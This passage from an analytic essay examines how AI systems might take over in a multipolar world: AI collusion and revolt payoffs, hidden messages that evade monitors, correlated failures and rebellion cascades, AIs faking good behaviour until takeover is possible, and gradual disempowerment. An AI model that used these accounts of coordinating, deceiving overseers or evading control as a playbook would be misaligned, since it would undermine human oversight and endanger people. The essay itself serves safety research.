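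Christiano rejects the first step for early systems. He argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that AIs will probably be too messy for anyone to understand by reading their code, so other AIs would have to watch how they behave, using much the same tools as people do. This matters a great deal for the timing of a first critical try, because if only much later AIs can bargain by reading code, the argument doesn't show that the first set of AIs with enough power will be able to coordinate.

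Ownership creates another problem for the first step. A company has good reason to inspect its own AI but no obvious reason to let a rival's AI inspect it. If AIs found a way to prove their intentions to each other, people might be able to use the same method to check the AIs' intentions, which would undermine the fourth step. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that people could have full access to the code and still not understand it.

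Copies of one model avoid much of this difficulty because they have the same weights. *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected*, another online post, notes that stories in which "the AI" takes over always involved many copies, coordinated well enough to count as one agent. The code argument is therefore more convincing for one company's fleet than for a coalition across several companies, although copies of a model may still differ in their goals.

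Christiano's other objection is to the fifth step, because he thinks people can make AIs check each other without relying on what the AIs want. Developers could train many AIs to criticise one another's proposals, and keep the AIs that raise the most compelling objections. To conclude that such checks will fail, Yudkowsky has to show both that the AIs would cooperate and that this kind of training wouldn't stop them. But the training takes place where a takeover is impossible, so how reassuring it is depends on one's answer to the rehearsal claim.

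### Why AIs with different goals might ally

Being able to make a deal doesn't give AIs a reason to make one against people. If they care nothing for humans, they presumably care nothing for each other either, and people might hope to play them off against one another. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that this hope is mistaken:

1. Several AIs want resources that people hold, each for its own purposes.
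2. Each would gain more by taking those resources jointly and dividing them than by helping people against the other AIs.
3. The AIs can negotiate with each other much faster and more precisely than with people, so the deals they reach leave people out.
4. They therefore ally against people without any loyalty to one another.

The following example of the second step uses invented numbers. Suppose the staple AI and the paperclip AI must each decide whether to join a revolt or report it. The revolt succeeds only if both join. The table gives the percentage of the world's resources each AI ends up with, listing the staple AI's share first.

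| | Paperclip AI joins | Paperclip AI reports |
|---|---|---|
| Staple AI joins | 45, 45 | 0, 10 |
| Staple AI reports | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

If both join, they lose 10% in the fighting and split the rest. If only one joins, people shut it down and reward the other. If both report, each keeps the 5% that people already allow it.

An AI that is sure its partner will join the revolt should join too, because a payoff of 45 is more than 10. An AI that expects its partner to report should report too, because 5 is more than 0. With these payoffs, joining is better on average whenever the partner is more than 12.5% likely to join, so the two AIs need very little trust in each other to start a revolt.

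People can change this by offering informers more. If the reward rises from 10 to 40, each AI needs to be more than 50% sure of its partner. At 45 or above, joining is never the better choice. But people would then be offering nearly half the world's resources to an AI they don't trust, and the AI might doubt that they would keep their promise. The essay compares a more typical offer to promising an AI two extra paperclips today while it is negotiating over a galaxy.

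The table also assumes that the allies keep their agreement after they win. Suppose the paperclip AI is stronger and is certain to seize everything afterwards. The staple AI would then get nothing from a successful revolt, so it should report the plan whatever the paperclip AI does. The second step then fails, because the weaker AI gains more from being protected from its ally than from helping it defeat people.

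Betrayal doesn't always prevent an alliance. If the two AIs are equally strong and each has an even chance of ending up with the 90%, the revolt is still worth 45 to each on average, so an AI that doesn't mind the gamble would join. If one AI is weaker, it might still join if it could be sure that a joint successor would protect its share. But then the alliance depends on being able to verify goals, which was the doubtful part of the code argument.

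The second step also fails if the AIs' goals are exactly opposed. An AI that wants as many staples as possible can't share the universe with one that wants there to be none. Most pairs of goals aren't like this. For example, an AI that wants staples and one that wants paperclips could each take half the universe.

The essay supports the third step with a story about colonisation. A member of a pre-industrial tribe tries to play two hostile industrial nations off against each other. The nations hate each other far more than they hate the tribe, but they also meet each other far more often than they meet the tribe. When the tribe offers to help one nation against its rival, the rival finds out and makes that nation a better offer. The two nations end up conspiring against the tribe.

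A commenter objected that colonising nations constantly fought each other, and that various tribes took one side or another. The choice of ally seems to have mattered, since the Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock. The essay's author asked how often colonised people ended up better off for it. This history is poor evidence that AIs would form a lasting alliance, but it also gives little reason to think that rivalry among AIs would protect people, because many tribes lost their land to powers that were at war with one another.

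The same commenter questioned the first step's assumption that every AI would be misaligned and want to take what people have. If some AIs cared about people at least a little, they might form a coalition around human interests, and the rest would have to form another against it. The commenter's example is the Second World War, in which the Allies had more in common with each other than the Axis powers did.

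### Keeping the AIs from coordinating

Eric Drexler, a researcher who argues that people can use superintelligent systems without trusting them, thinks developers can make collusion very hard. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* lists the conditions that matter:

| | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|---|
| Number of AIs | few need to take part | many need to take part |
| Defectors | the plot can survive some | one is enough to ruin it |
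| Similarity | the AIs share a history and aims | their histories differ and their aims conflict |
| Communication | any two can exchange information freely | information flows only through limited channels |
| Repetition | they deal with each other repeatedly and see the results | each makes a single decision and sees little |
| Shared knowledge | they all know that these conditions hold | they lack this knowledge |

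Drexler thinks developers have practical reasons to choose the right-hand column anyway. To get a reliable answer to a hard question, they might ask several different models for proposals and use others to look for mistakes. Any one of these critics could expose a misleading answer.

How much the critics help depends on how many of them it takes to block a plan and whether they fail independently. Suppose there are three, and each independently has a 10% chance of colluding. If any honest critic can block a dangerous plan, it gets through only if all three collude, which has a 0.1% chance. If all three must be honest to block it, one colluder is enough, and the chance is about 27%. If the critics are copies with the same flaw, so that either all of them collude or none do, the chance is 10% in both cases. A developer that replaces three different critics with three copies may therefore lose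 most of the protection without reducing the number of AIs.

Developers can also limit what each AI knows. A commenter on *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* described an AI that checks a patient's treatment plan, loses all memory of it within milliseconds, and then assesses whether a building is stable. It doesn't know who sent either request or whether anyone is watching. Such an AI has hardly any opportunity to plan a revolt, however well it reasons.

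These measures block AIs from coordinating but don't reduce their combined strength, and they may be hard to maintain. AIs might hide messages in ordinary work, for instance through slight changes of phrasing or odd but harmless programming habits. People could ask another AI to look for such messages, but a message it finds might persuade it to join the plot. Drexler's design also works better for systems that answer questions than for agents on long tasks, which often need memory and contact with other agents to be useful.

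Carlsmith thinks preventing coordination could be an important defence against AIs that are only somewhat superhuman. He expects it to be much harder with highly superintelligent ones, especially where people can't understand what the AIs are doing. A set of AIs might therefore have enough combined power years before it can coordinate. The first critical try could then come when a company gives its existing agents a shared memory or a new way to send messages, even if no one has built a stronger model.

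## The view that AI systems could fail together without cooperating

Keeping AIs apart protects people only if the AIs need each other's help to do harm. Many of them might misbehave in the same few weeks for a shared reason, without exchanging a message. In that case, a multipolar world would reach a critical point when people could no longer recover from such a failure.

Christiano set out this view in a 2019 essay, "What failure looks like". Part I describes a slow loss of control that people may never notice. Part II describes a sudden one, and in effect defines the critical point for AIs collectively, as the point when society could no longer recover from a "correlated automation failure". In such a failure, many of the automated systems that people depend on stop doing what people intended at around the same time. AIs that could cause such a failure have what Carlsmith later called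 a correlation advantage, usually the short-term kind.

### How useful systems become dangerous

Christiano's account runs roughly like this:

1. Developers train AI by trying out huge numbers of ways for it to behave and keeping those that score well.
2. Some of the resulting systems want influence. They score well too, because people give more responsibility to a system that does its job well.
3. As long as people can catch and correct them, these systems do useful work and look harmless.
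4. People hand over more and more of the economy, the police and the armed forces, until they could no longer recover if many systems failed together.
5. The systems' incentives then change. They may gain more by securing influence after a collapse than by continuing to play by the rules.
6. A war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack sets off the first failures. These make conditions stranger for other systems, which fail in turn, and frightened people make mistakes of their own.
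7. When the shock is over, people face capable systems that they can't get rid of.

The last step makes this different from an ordinary accident. Engineers can restart power stations after a blackout, but AI systems that have failed might resist people's attempts to fix them.

Christiano said he didn't know how often the second step would happen. He worried because influence is useful for many goals, while only a few goals match what the developers intended. But training changes a model gradually, so it might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is clever enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. On balance, he found it very plausible that influence-seeking systems would appear by default.

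Once AI systems that seek influence exist, people may struggle to remove them. If people give more power to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to get power. If only other AIs can oversee these systems, some of the overseers may also seek influence.

In this account, the critical point depends on the state of the world as much as on the AIs. Christiano expects the catastrophe to come during a crisis, because that is when recovery first becomes impossible. A country might manage to run its electricity grid by hand for a month in peacetime, but not while an enemy is bombing it. So the country could pass a critical point when a war breaks out and return to safety when the war ends, even with the same AIs running throughout. In Yudkowsky's version, by contrast, the danger begins when an AI becomes capable enough.

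There may be no visible collapse. Christiano also imagines military leaders giving an order one day and finding that the automated forces ignore it. They panic and try to respond, but their response relies on the same kind of systems.

One reader of the essay doubted the fifth step, arguing that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they might police each other. As a comparison, this reader said that all the world's leaders could launch coups at the same time, and society might never recover, but nobody thinks this is likely. Another reader replied that something similar happened in China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders seized power for themselves. The second reader thought most leaders today hold back because a coup would gain them nothing they don't already have. That reason would not apply to AIs that want much more than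 people allow them.

Another complaint was that the essay is vague about which failures people could survive. It doesn't specify whether AIs would need to control armies or only basic infrastructure. This is a weakness in a definition of a critical point, because nobody can check whether society has already passed that point.

### When the critical point might come

Christiano did not think society had passed the critical point when he gave the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* in February 2023. He considered what would happen if every system trained with deep learning, the method behind modern AI, turned on people at once. He thought people would probably be all right, though he didn't find it totally obvious. He expected this to change as AIs came to run factories and data centres, write most code and do most of the monitoring of other AIs. Even in his optimistic scenarios,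 AIs eventually could take over if they all acted together, but people don't let that happen until they have good reason to believe that the AIs won't.

By November 2026 he was much more worried. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he said while opening the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. By "takeover" he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought the odds of this were roughly even if development continues as fast as possible. He also saw a meaningful risk of it within six to twelve months.

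About a week later, Christiano told Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was more like 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers take no precautions that slow them down (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but Constantin reports that he was speaking as a private citizen (*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026). In a statement when he joined in September, he had warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (quoted in Gibbs, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, 2026).

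These figures are one expert's judgement and cover AI takeover of any kind. They also don't closely fit the 2019 scenario, which assumes that society already depends on AI for most of what it does. But Christiano's main worry for the coming year is that AI will improve so quickly that developers lose control of it. He allowed for this in 2019, when he wrote that with fast enough progress the same basic problems would arise inside an AI lab instead of across the world. The systems that fail together might then be one company's research agents, with far fewer outside systems able to resist them.

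### Why separate systems might fail at the same time

Christiano suggested in a 2023 talk that AIs could all turn on people in the same period without coordinating, because the opportunity would arise for all of them at once. A misaligned AI has good reason to behave until a takeover becomes possible. If the AIs share the same flaw, they may all change their behaviour at that point.

As with the staple and paperclip AIs, whether an AI should rebel also depends on what it expects the others to do. Christiano compares this to a human revolt, and describes several ways in which AIs that all behave could tip into rebellion:

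- A war or other shock makes it harder for people to notice problems and respond to them.
- A few AIs misbehave, the world starts to look out of control, and others decide that their chance has come.
- AIs tell each other that they think the time is right. This is coordination, so isolating them would help.

The easier it is for AIs to overpower people, the fewer of them have to rebel before the rest follow.

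A small change in one AI can determine whether such a cascade spreads. Suppose there are ten AIs. The first will rebel if a shock occurs, the second if it sees one other AI rebel, the third if it sees two, and so on. If a shock occurs, all ten rebel. But if the second AI instead needs to see two others rebel, only the first rebels. The two populations are almost identical, and someone who tested each AI separately would have little reason to expect such different results.

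Carlsmith likewise names war, disaster and other breakdowns of social order as common causes. Besides the hope of sharing the winnings, he gives two reasons in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* why others might follow a first mover:

- The first mover may itself cause the disorder that makes it easier for others to succeed.
- If people catch and correct the first mover, the other AIs may end up in a worse position. People might inspect all of them more closely, for instance, so those with something to hide would have to act now or never.

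The second reason means that a strong human response to one failure could set off others. To prevent this, people would have to secure the remaining AIs before those AIs learned that the first had been caught.

One of Carlsmith's readers pointed out that the trigger could be practically anything. If enough AIs wait for the same striking event and act as soon as they notice it, they will act within a short time of each other.

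### What a shared cause does to the odds

Suppose that ten AI systems each have a 5% chance of failing in a given month, and that disaster requires at least six to fail in the same month.

If the failures are independent, the chance that exactly six fail is 210 × 0.05⁶ × 0.95⁴, or about 2.7 in a million, where 210 is the number of ways to choose six systems out of ten. Adding the chances that seven or more fail brings the total to about 2.8 in a million.

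Now suppose that in 1% of months a shared cause makes all ten systems fail. To keep each system's overall chance of failing at 5%, its chance of failing in any other month must be about 4%.

| | Chance that a given system fails | Chance that six or more fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 5% | About 3 in a million |
| A shared cause brings down all ten in 1% of months | 5% | About 1% |

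The shared cause makes disaster about 3,600 times more likely, although each system still has a 5% failure rate. Testing one system would therefore not reveal the difference. Even if the shared cause occurred in only one month in 10,000, disaster would be nearly 40 times as likely as with independent failures.

The same applies to safety measures. Dung and Mai point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2026) that ten safety techniques that always fail together give no more protection than one.

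So a great deal depends on whether real AI systems fail independently, and researchers have measured this for some kinds of failure.

### Copies of one model

Copies of the same model have the same weights, so they are likely to make similar mistakes. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that the choices of such copies are highly correlated and that consistent mistakes therefore compound.

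*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measures the effect for large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots and most agents. In its experiments, agents answered 50 forecasting questions, and the paper compared which ones each agent got wrong. Across four model families, the errors of two agents running the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together.

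At that level, ten agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters (10 ÷ [1 + 9 × 0.68]). A market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70.2% of the time.

But shared weights alone don't determine what the copies do. When the experimenters told some agents to bet against the truth, those agents' errors were negatively correlated with the honest agents' errors. Instructions can therefore make copies' errors less correlated, or more correlated if a company sends every copy the same bad instruction.

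### Models from different developers

In a multipolar world, it matters more whether models from rival companies fail together. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong.

| Models compared | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
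|---|---|---|---|
| 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. But the mistakes of accurate models were more alike than those of inaccurate ones, even across different companies and designs. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, though neither company has announced any link between the two.

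Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any of the 20 firms, compared with the roughly 0.3% expected if the firms' decisions were independent. This is probably the closest the study comes to the ten-system calculation, since it measures how often a whole group of models fails the same person. However, some firms may have used the same model, and an unsuitable applicant should expect many rejections even from firms that judge independently.

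Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond what chance would produce by the maximum possible. For example, two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them if their mistakes were independent. If they actually agree on 91%, they score (91 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82), or 0.5. A score of 0 means the models are no more alike than independent models would be. On this measure too, more capable models make more similar mistakes.

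In the same study, nine models graded the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for each model's accuracy. In one case, a judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a more capable Llama model as only 67% correct. When people use one AI to check another, the monitor may therefore be worst at spotting the mistakes it would make itself.

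More recent work has found the same pattern in other tasks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A majority vote among five of them improved reliability less than half as much as a vote among five independent programs would have.

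In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. The models are now old, and part of the correlation may come from Spiro defining an error as the gap between the forecast and what happened. By this definition, two forecasters who knew nothing about the events and answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

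The results of other studies also depend heavily on what the models are compared with. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gave more than 70 models open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. Among the 25 models the paper reports in detail, answers from different models were on average 71% to 82% similar in meaning. Answers picked at random from the whole collection were only 10% to 20% similar.

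Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that this comparison is weak, because answers to the same request naturally resemble each other more than answers to unrelated requests. They concluded that this explains much of the similarity, but not all of it. They also found that the right prompt reliably makes the answers more varied. Producing similar metaphors isn't a failure, so the original study is less relevant here than the studies that count mistakes.

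*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues that there is no neutral way to say that models agree "too much". That judgment depends on how one expects independent models to behave, and on which models and questions one includes. For example, if some questions would mislead almost anyone, models that give the same wrong answers to them may have nothing special in common.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to account for such traps. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. They then measured, across ten sets of test questions, how much more often the pair gave the same wrong answer than this estimate predicted. On a scale where 0 is chance, the pairs most similar in how they generate text scored about 0.17, and the least similar pairs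 about 0.09.

The researchers judged how similar two models were by compressing their answers to unrelated requests together, because files that share patterns take up less space when compressed together. Pairs of models whose answers differed only in meaning failed together about as often as pairs whose answers had similar meanings.

The measures can't be compared directly, but they support the same conclusion. Rival companies' models are not independent, and choosing models that work differently reduces the overlap without removing it. A person who relies on five companies' models has more protection than someone who relies on one, but less than five independent models would give.

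### From shared mistakes to shared power-seeking

None of these studies measured whether models seek power, or whether they would do so at the same time. A model usually gets a chemistry question wrong because it lacks some knowledge, but an AI that takes over a server does so because of its goals and its estimate of what it can do without being stopped or punished. Two models might share many gaps in their knowledge and still have quite different goals, since each company decides how its own models should behave.

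The studies also gave all the models the same questions, but ten AIs running a port, a bank and eight other businesses would face different situations every day. They might all have the same hidden flaw and still fail years apart, unless something triggers the flaw in all of them at once.

Another limitation is that most of the studies compare models two at a time, whereas a disaster depends on how many fail together. In the ten-system example, the shared cause gives any two systems a correlation of only 0.19. Suppose instead that the only cause of failure strikes in 10% of months and brings down five systems at random. Each system still has a 5% chance of failing, and the correlation between any two is now 0.42, but six systems never fail together, so the disaster never happens. A high correlation between pairs of models is a reason to look for shared causes, but it doesn't show how many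 systems one cause could bring down.

There is some indirect evidence that misalignment itself could have shared causes. Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for aligning AI and seven conditions under which such techniques might fail. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train their models:

- training on human feedback
- training on feedback from another AI
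- using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model

All three techniques could fail under the same five conditions, which include models learning early in training to fake good behaviour, and models behaving well in training but applying the wrong lesson in new situations. If rival companies rely on these techniques, one unexpected fact about how AI learns could leave all their models misaligned.

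This analysis is theoretical and is presented as exploratory. It concerns whether models become misaligned, and misaligned models might still act at different times. But a correlated failure needs only a flaw that many systems share and a reason for them all to act on it at once. Shared misalignment would be such a flaw, and a war or an obvious opportunity to take over would provide the reason.

Evidence from everyday use may not settle the matter either. If Christiano is right, misaligned AIs behave well until a takeover becomes possible. Until then, an observer would see very little power-seeking, and the few cases would probably look unrelated. The observer would see much the same if the AIs were well aligned. So a long period of good behaviour is weaker evidence against correlated power-seeking than against, say, correlated mistakes in arithmetic.

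### If the failures come one at a time

One reply is that real failures will be spread out, and people will notice and repair each one before the next. The ten-system example shows how much quick repairs can help. Suppose its window was a month because each repair takes that long. If people learn to repair a system in two weeks, the window shrinks to two weeks, and each system's chance of failing within it falls to about 2.5%. The chance of six independent failures in one window then drops from about 3 in a million to about 5 in 100 million.

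Faster repairs do much less against a cause that makes all ten systems fail on the same afternoon. But many shared causes would probably act more slowly. If ten systems have the same flaw but meet the conditions that trigger it at different times, the first failure gives people a chance to find the flaw and fix it in the other nine. In this respect, a shared flaw is easier to deal with than ten different ones, as long as the first failure is survivable and people understand what caused it.

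Operators may not notice when their AIs fail together. *Scaling Sameness*, Gradient Institute's explainer on the risks of using many similar AIs, points out that a shared failure can look exactly like agreement. If three AIs check a design and all miss the same fault, their operator sees three approvals. The institute recommends including some checks of a different kind, such as human reviewers or fixed rules, and treating unanimous answers to difficult new questions as a warning sign.

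Developers may also train away a failure without fixing its cause. In his 2023 talk, Christiano imagined an AI that disables a server, after which its developers train it not to do that. The AI might learn to stop misbehaving, or it might learn to misbehave only when nobody will be able to penalize it afterwards. Either lesson would make it behave well in training, and he didn't know which one a model would learn. He thought small local failures could be excellent evidence that something was wrong with the way developers train AI, but if developers just train each one away, the AIs may learn that the next attempt has to be bigger.

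## The view that control could be lost with no deciding moment

Some writers think people could lose control of their future even if no AIs conspire and nothing breaks down. Power would pass to AI systems through many ordinary decisions, most of them sensible for whoever made them. This differs from a correlated failure, which begins when AI systems stop doing what people intended.

Distinguishing a try from a point of no return helps in asking whether this involves a first critical try. In a try, someone acts and the action decides the outcome, as when a developer switches on a model or a group of AIs revolts. A point of no return is a time after which humans can no longer regain control, and nobody has to do anything special at that moment. A fatal try always creates a point of no return, but people can also pass one without a fatal try. Similarly, a pilot flying out over the ocean passes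 a point of no return when there is too little fuel left to get back. The engine sounds the same as before, so a pilot who isn't watching the gauge won't know.

### Getting what people can measure

Part I of Christiano's 2019 essay describes a loss of control with no deciding moment. He starts from the fact that developers can most easily train AI towards goals they can measure. For example, it is easier to persuade someone than to help them find out what is true, and easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime.

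At first this does little harm, because the measures roughly match what people want. But the match gets worse as AI improves. Companies raise profits by manipulating customers and influencing regulators, and police forces keep complaints down by hiding their failures. People notice some of this and add new rules and measures, but AI systems then learn to satisfy those too. Eventually human reasoning can't compete with manipulation that keeps improving through trial and error.

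Christiano called this a "slow-rolling catastrophe", and thought there might be no single point at which people agree that things have gone wrong. The scenario has no critical try, because no single action decides the outcome. There is presumably a point of no return, when people can no longer tell good advice from manipulation well enough to organise a reform, but he gives no way to date it. The choice claim fits this scenario less well than the moment claim does, because each AI keeps scoring well and never has to choose between taking over and holding back.

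### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, gave a more detailed story in 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In it, humans die out although no single person, company or AI is the cause:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language and planning. Competing companies turn it into software that recommends business decisions.
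2. Managers find that the software can run their staff directly. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads to nearly every industry.
3. The most automated companies, in fields such as construction, materials and utilities, trade more and more with one another. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.
4. One of them develops a version of the software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace most of the web's human workers, who get generous retirement packages.
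5. The companies switch from banks to digital currencies, which leaves auditors with little to examine. Goods are so cheap that nobody can show a court that consumers have suffered.
6. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, people depend on their facilities, which are also well defended.
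7. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

In Critch's second version, companies automate engineering before management. In a third, banks automate to keep up and governments demand regular reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and the others relax their own rules or fall behind. Some people ask their governments to shut the web down, but the governments find that this would mean fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who relies on them. A fourth version takes little more than a year. Automated trading organisations give people free houses and food, and most people are delighted until it is too late.

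These versions share what he calls a "robust agent-agnostic process", which tends towards the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert online), who helped with the idea, adds that such processes are better explained by roles, such as producer and consumer, than by what particular firms do. An investigator would therefore ask whether there are monopolies or unions, and how regulation works.

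Withholding the management software released in the first version would not have saved anyone, because the second version reaches the same end by another route. If a critical try has to decide the outcome, then neither that release nor any other single company's choice in these stories counts as one. Only choices that change the conditions for every company at once, such as adopting a treaty or a law, might count. Critch says it is sometimes easier to persuade the whole group not to go to the restaurant than to persuade one member.

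The stories explain what a robust process would be, but they are not evidence that the real economy contains the one they describe, since Critch wrote them all to end the same way. One commenter pointed out that the slow versions also require people to keep failing to coordinate for years, even though they have the opportunity and good reasons to shut the systems down.

### Whether aligned firms would do this

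In the comments, Christiano questioned the story. He asked why a company would end up working against its shareholders if its AI is aligned with them. He argued that competition forces companies to produce a lot but doesn't determine who benefits from the proceeds. Humans also compete and trade, and they mostly end up making things that humans want. An aligned AI chief executive could warn the board about where things were heading. If oxygen ran short, aligned AIs should work as hard to secure it as they do to secure electricity for their factories. He also thought that a company would lose very little efficiency by keeping human values.

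Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and that a system that is almost perfectly aligned may not be good enough. He compared multiplying 1 by itself a million times, which gives 1, with doing the same to 0.9999, which gives practically zero. Similarly, if an AI has a 99.99% chance of getting each decision right, its chance of getting 10,000 in a row right is only about 37%. But these odds are alarming only if people can't correct the mistakes afterwards.

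In his main answer, a board at first meets its AI chief executive regularly to check that the company is still doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, which antitrust law may make harder.

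This invented example shows how companies could get stuck. Suppose ten companies can each gain 3 by dropping human oversight, but each company that does so makes all ten lose 1.

| | Effect on a company |
|---|---|
| It alone drops oversight | Gains 2 |
| All ten drop oversight | Each loses 7 |
| After all ten have dropped it, one restores it alone | That company loses another 2 |
| After all ten have dropped it, all restore it | Each recovers the 7 it lost |

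Each company could restore its oversight at any time, but none has a reason to unless the others do too. A rule binding all ten companies would solve the problem. Another commenter thought that well-aligned AIs might negotiate such a rule for their owners, in which case aligning each AI with its own user might be enough after all.

Christiano concluded that good alignment between each AI and its user would basically resolve the problems in the stories. Critch summed up his view as "Failing to cooperate on alignment is the problem". He expects companies to deploy an AI when it is reliable enough to give them an advantage, even if it isn't reliable enough to keep humanity safe. The two left open how much alignment affects the timing of deployment.

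Christiano seems right that the end of the production web story requires misaligned AIs. An AI that served its shareholders even moderately well would not let them suffocate, and Critch writes that the companies' true objectives are opaque and differ from what anyone intended. Critch's stronger point is that competition might lead companies to accept a little more misalignment every year, so there is never one failure that everybody can see.

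### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even if every AI does the task its user gives it. They say people keep large institutions working roughly in their interests in two ways. People act deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and the institutions also depend on people to function. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more, and is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

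They apply this to three systems:

- **The economy.** In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies make what people want because people have money, which they mostly earn by working. If AI does the work, that money goes elsewhere.
- **The state.** Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare an AI-run state to countries that live on oil revenue, which can afford to pay less attention to their citizens. AI could also help governments to predict and stop protests.
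- **Culture.** In the past, an idea that did great harm to the communities that held it tended to disappear along with them. If AI systems can create and spread ideas among themselves, ideas no longer need healthy human communities to survive.

An early example of the last is "Sydney", a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories and posts about it entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in other companies' models, though the harm so far has been small.

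Attempts to use one system to correct another could fail. For instance, if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think the three systems could therefore make one another worse at serving people, who might eventually be unable to secure even food and shelter.

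The early signs might be reassuring, especially to someone who watched only wages. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise for much of the transition as AI takes over tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them.

This account has no critical try either. Kulveit and colleagues call the result "effectively irreversible", but leave future research to find the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised. They also quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result, with most of that risk falling between 2030 and 2040. The estimate is a personal judgement, unsupported by any model of the process.

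Some related accounts do include a decisive event. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes AI harms that slowly weaken society until some event sets off an irreversible collapse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes smaller disruptions that build up until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. The date of such an event may be a poor guide to when people lost control. If the same shock would have been harmless ten years earlier, the important change happened during those ten years.

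### Replies to the argument

*Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the economist Tyler Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, questions whether humans were ever in control, since an individual has almost no bargaining power against an organised society, with or without AI. The post also expects AI to be cheap and fairly decentralised, with checks and balances and plenty of human ownership.

The first point is true of individuals, but it doesn't answer an argument about people collectively. A worker who can't change a government alone may still belong to a workforce that the government needs. Ownership is a better reply, though it may not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who pointed out that England's landed aristocrats were in a very strong position when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Another critic thought the feedback loops would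 be much weaker as long as the owners of capital are human and understand what their AIs are doing, but agreed that these conditions would be hard to restore once lost.

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, supports the argument. He expects that at every level, those who hand more control to AIs will outcompete those who hand over less. If he is right, spreading ownership widely could even make things worse by giving more owners a reason to compete.

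Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and that the people in them hardly resist losing power. People have resisted in the past. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička expects conflict between people whose living depends on AI and people who have lost out because of it. He also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union perhaps better able than the United States to cope with job losses.

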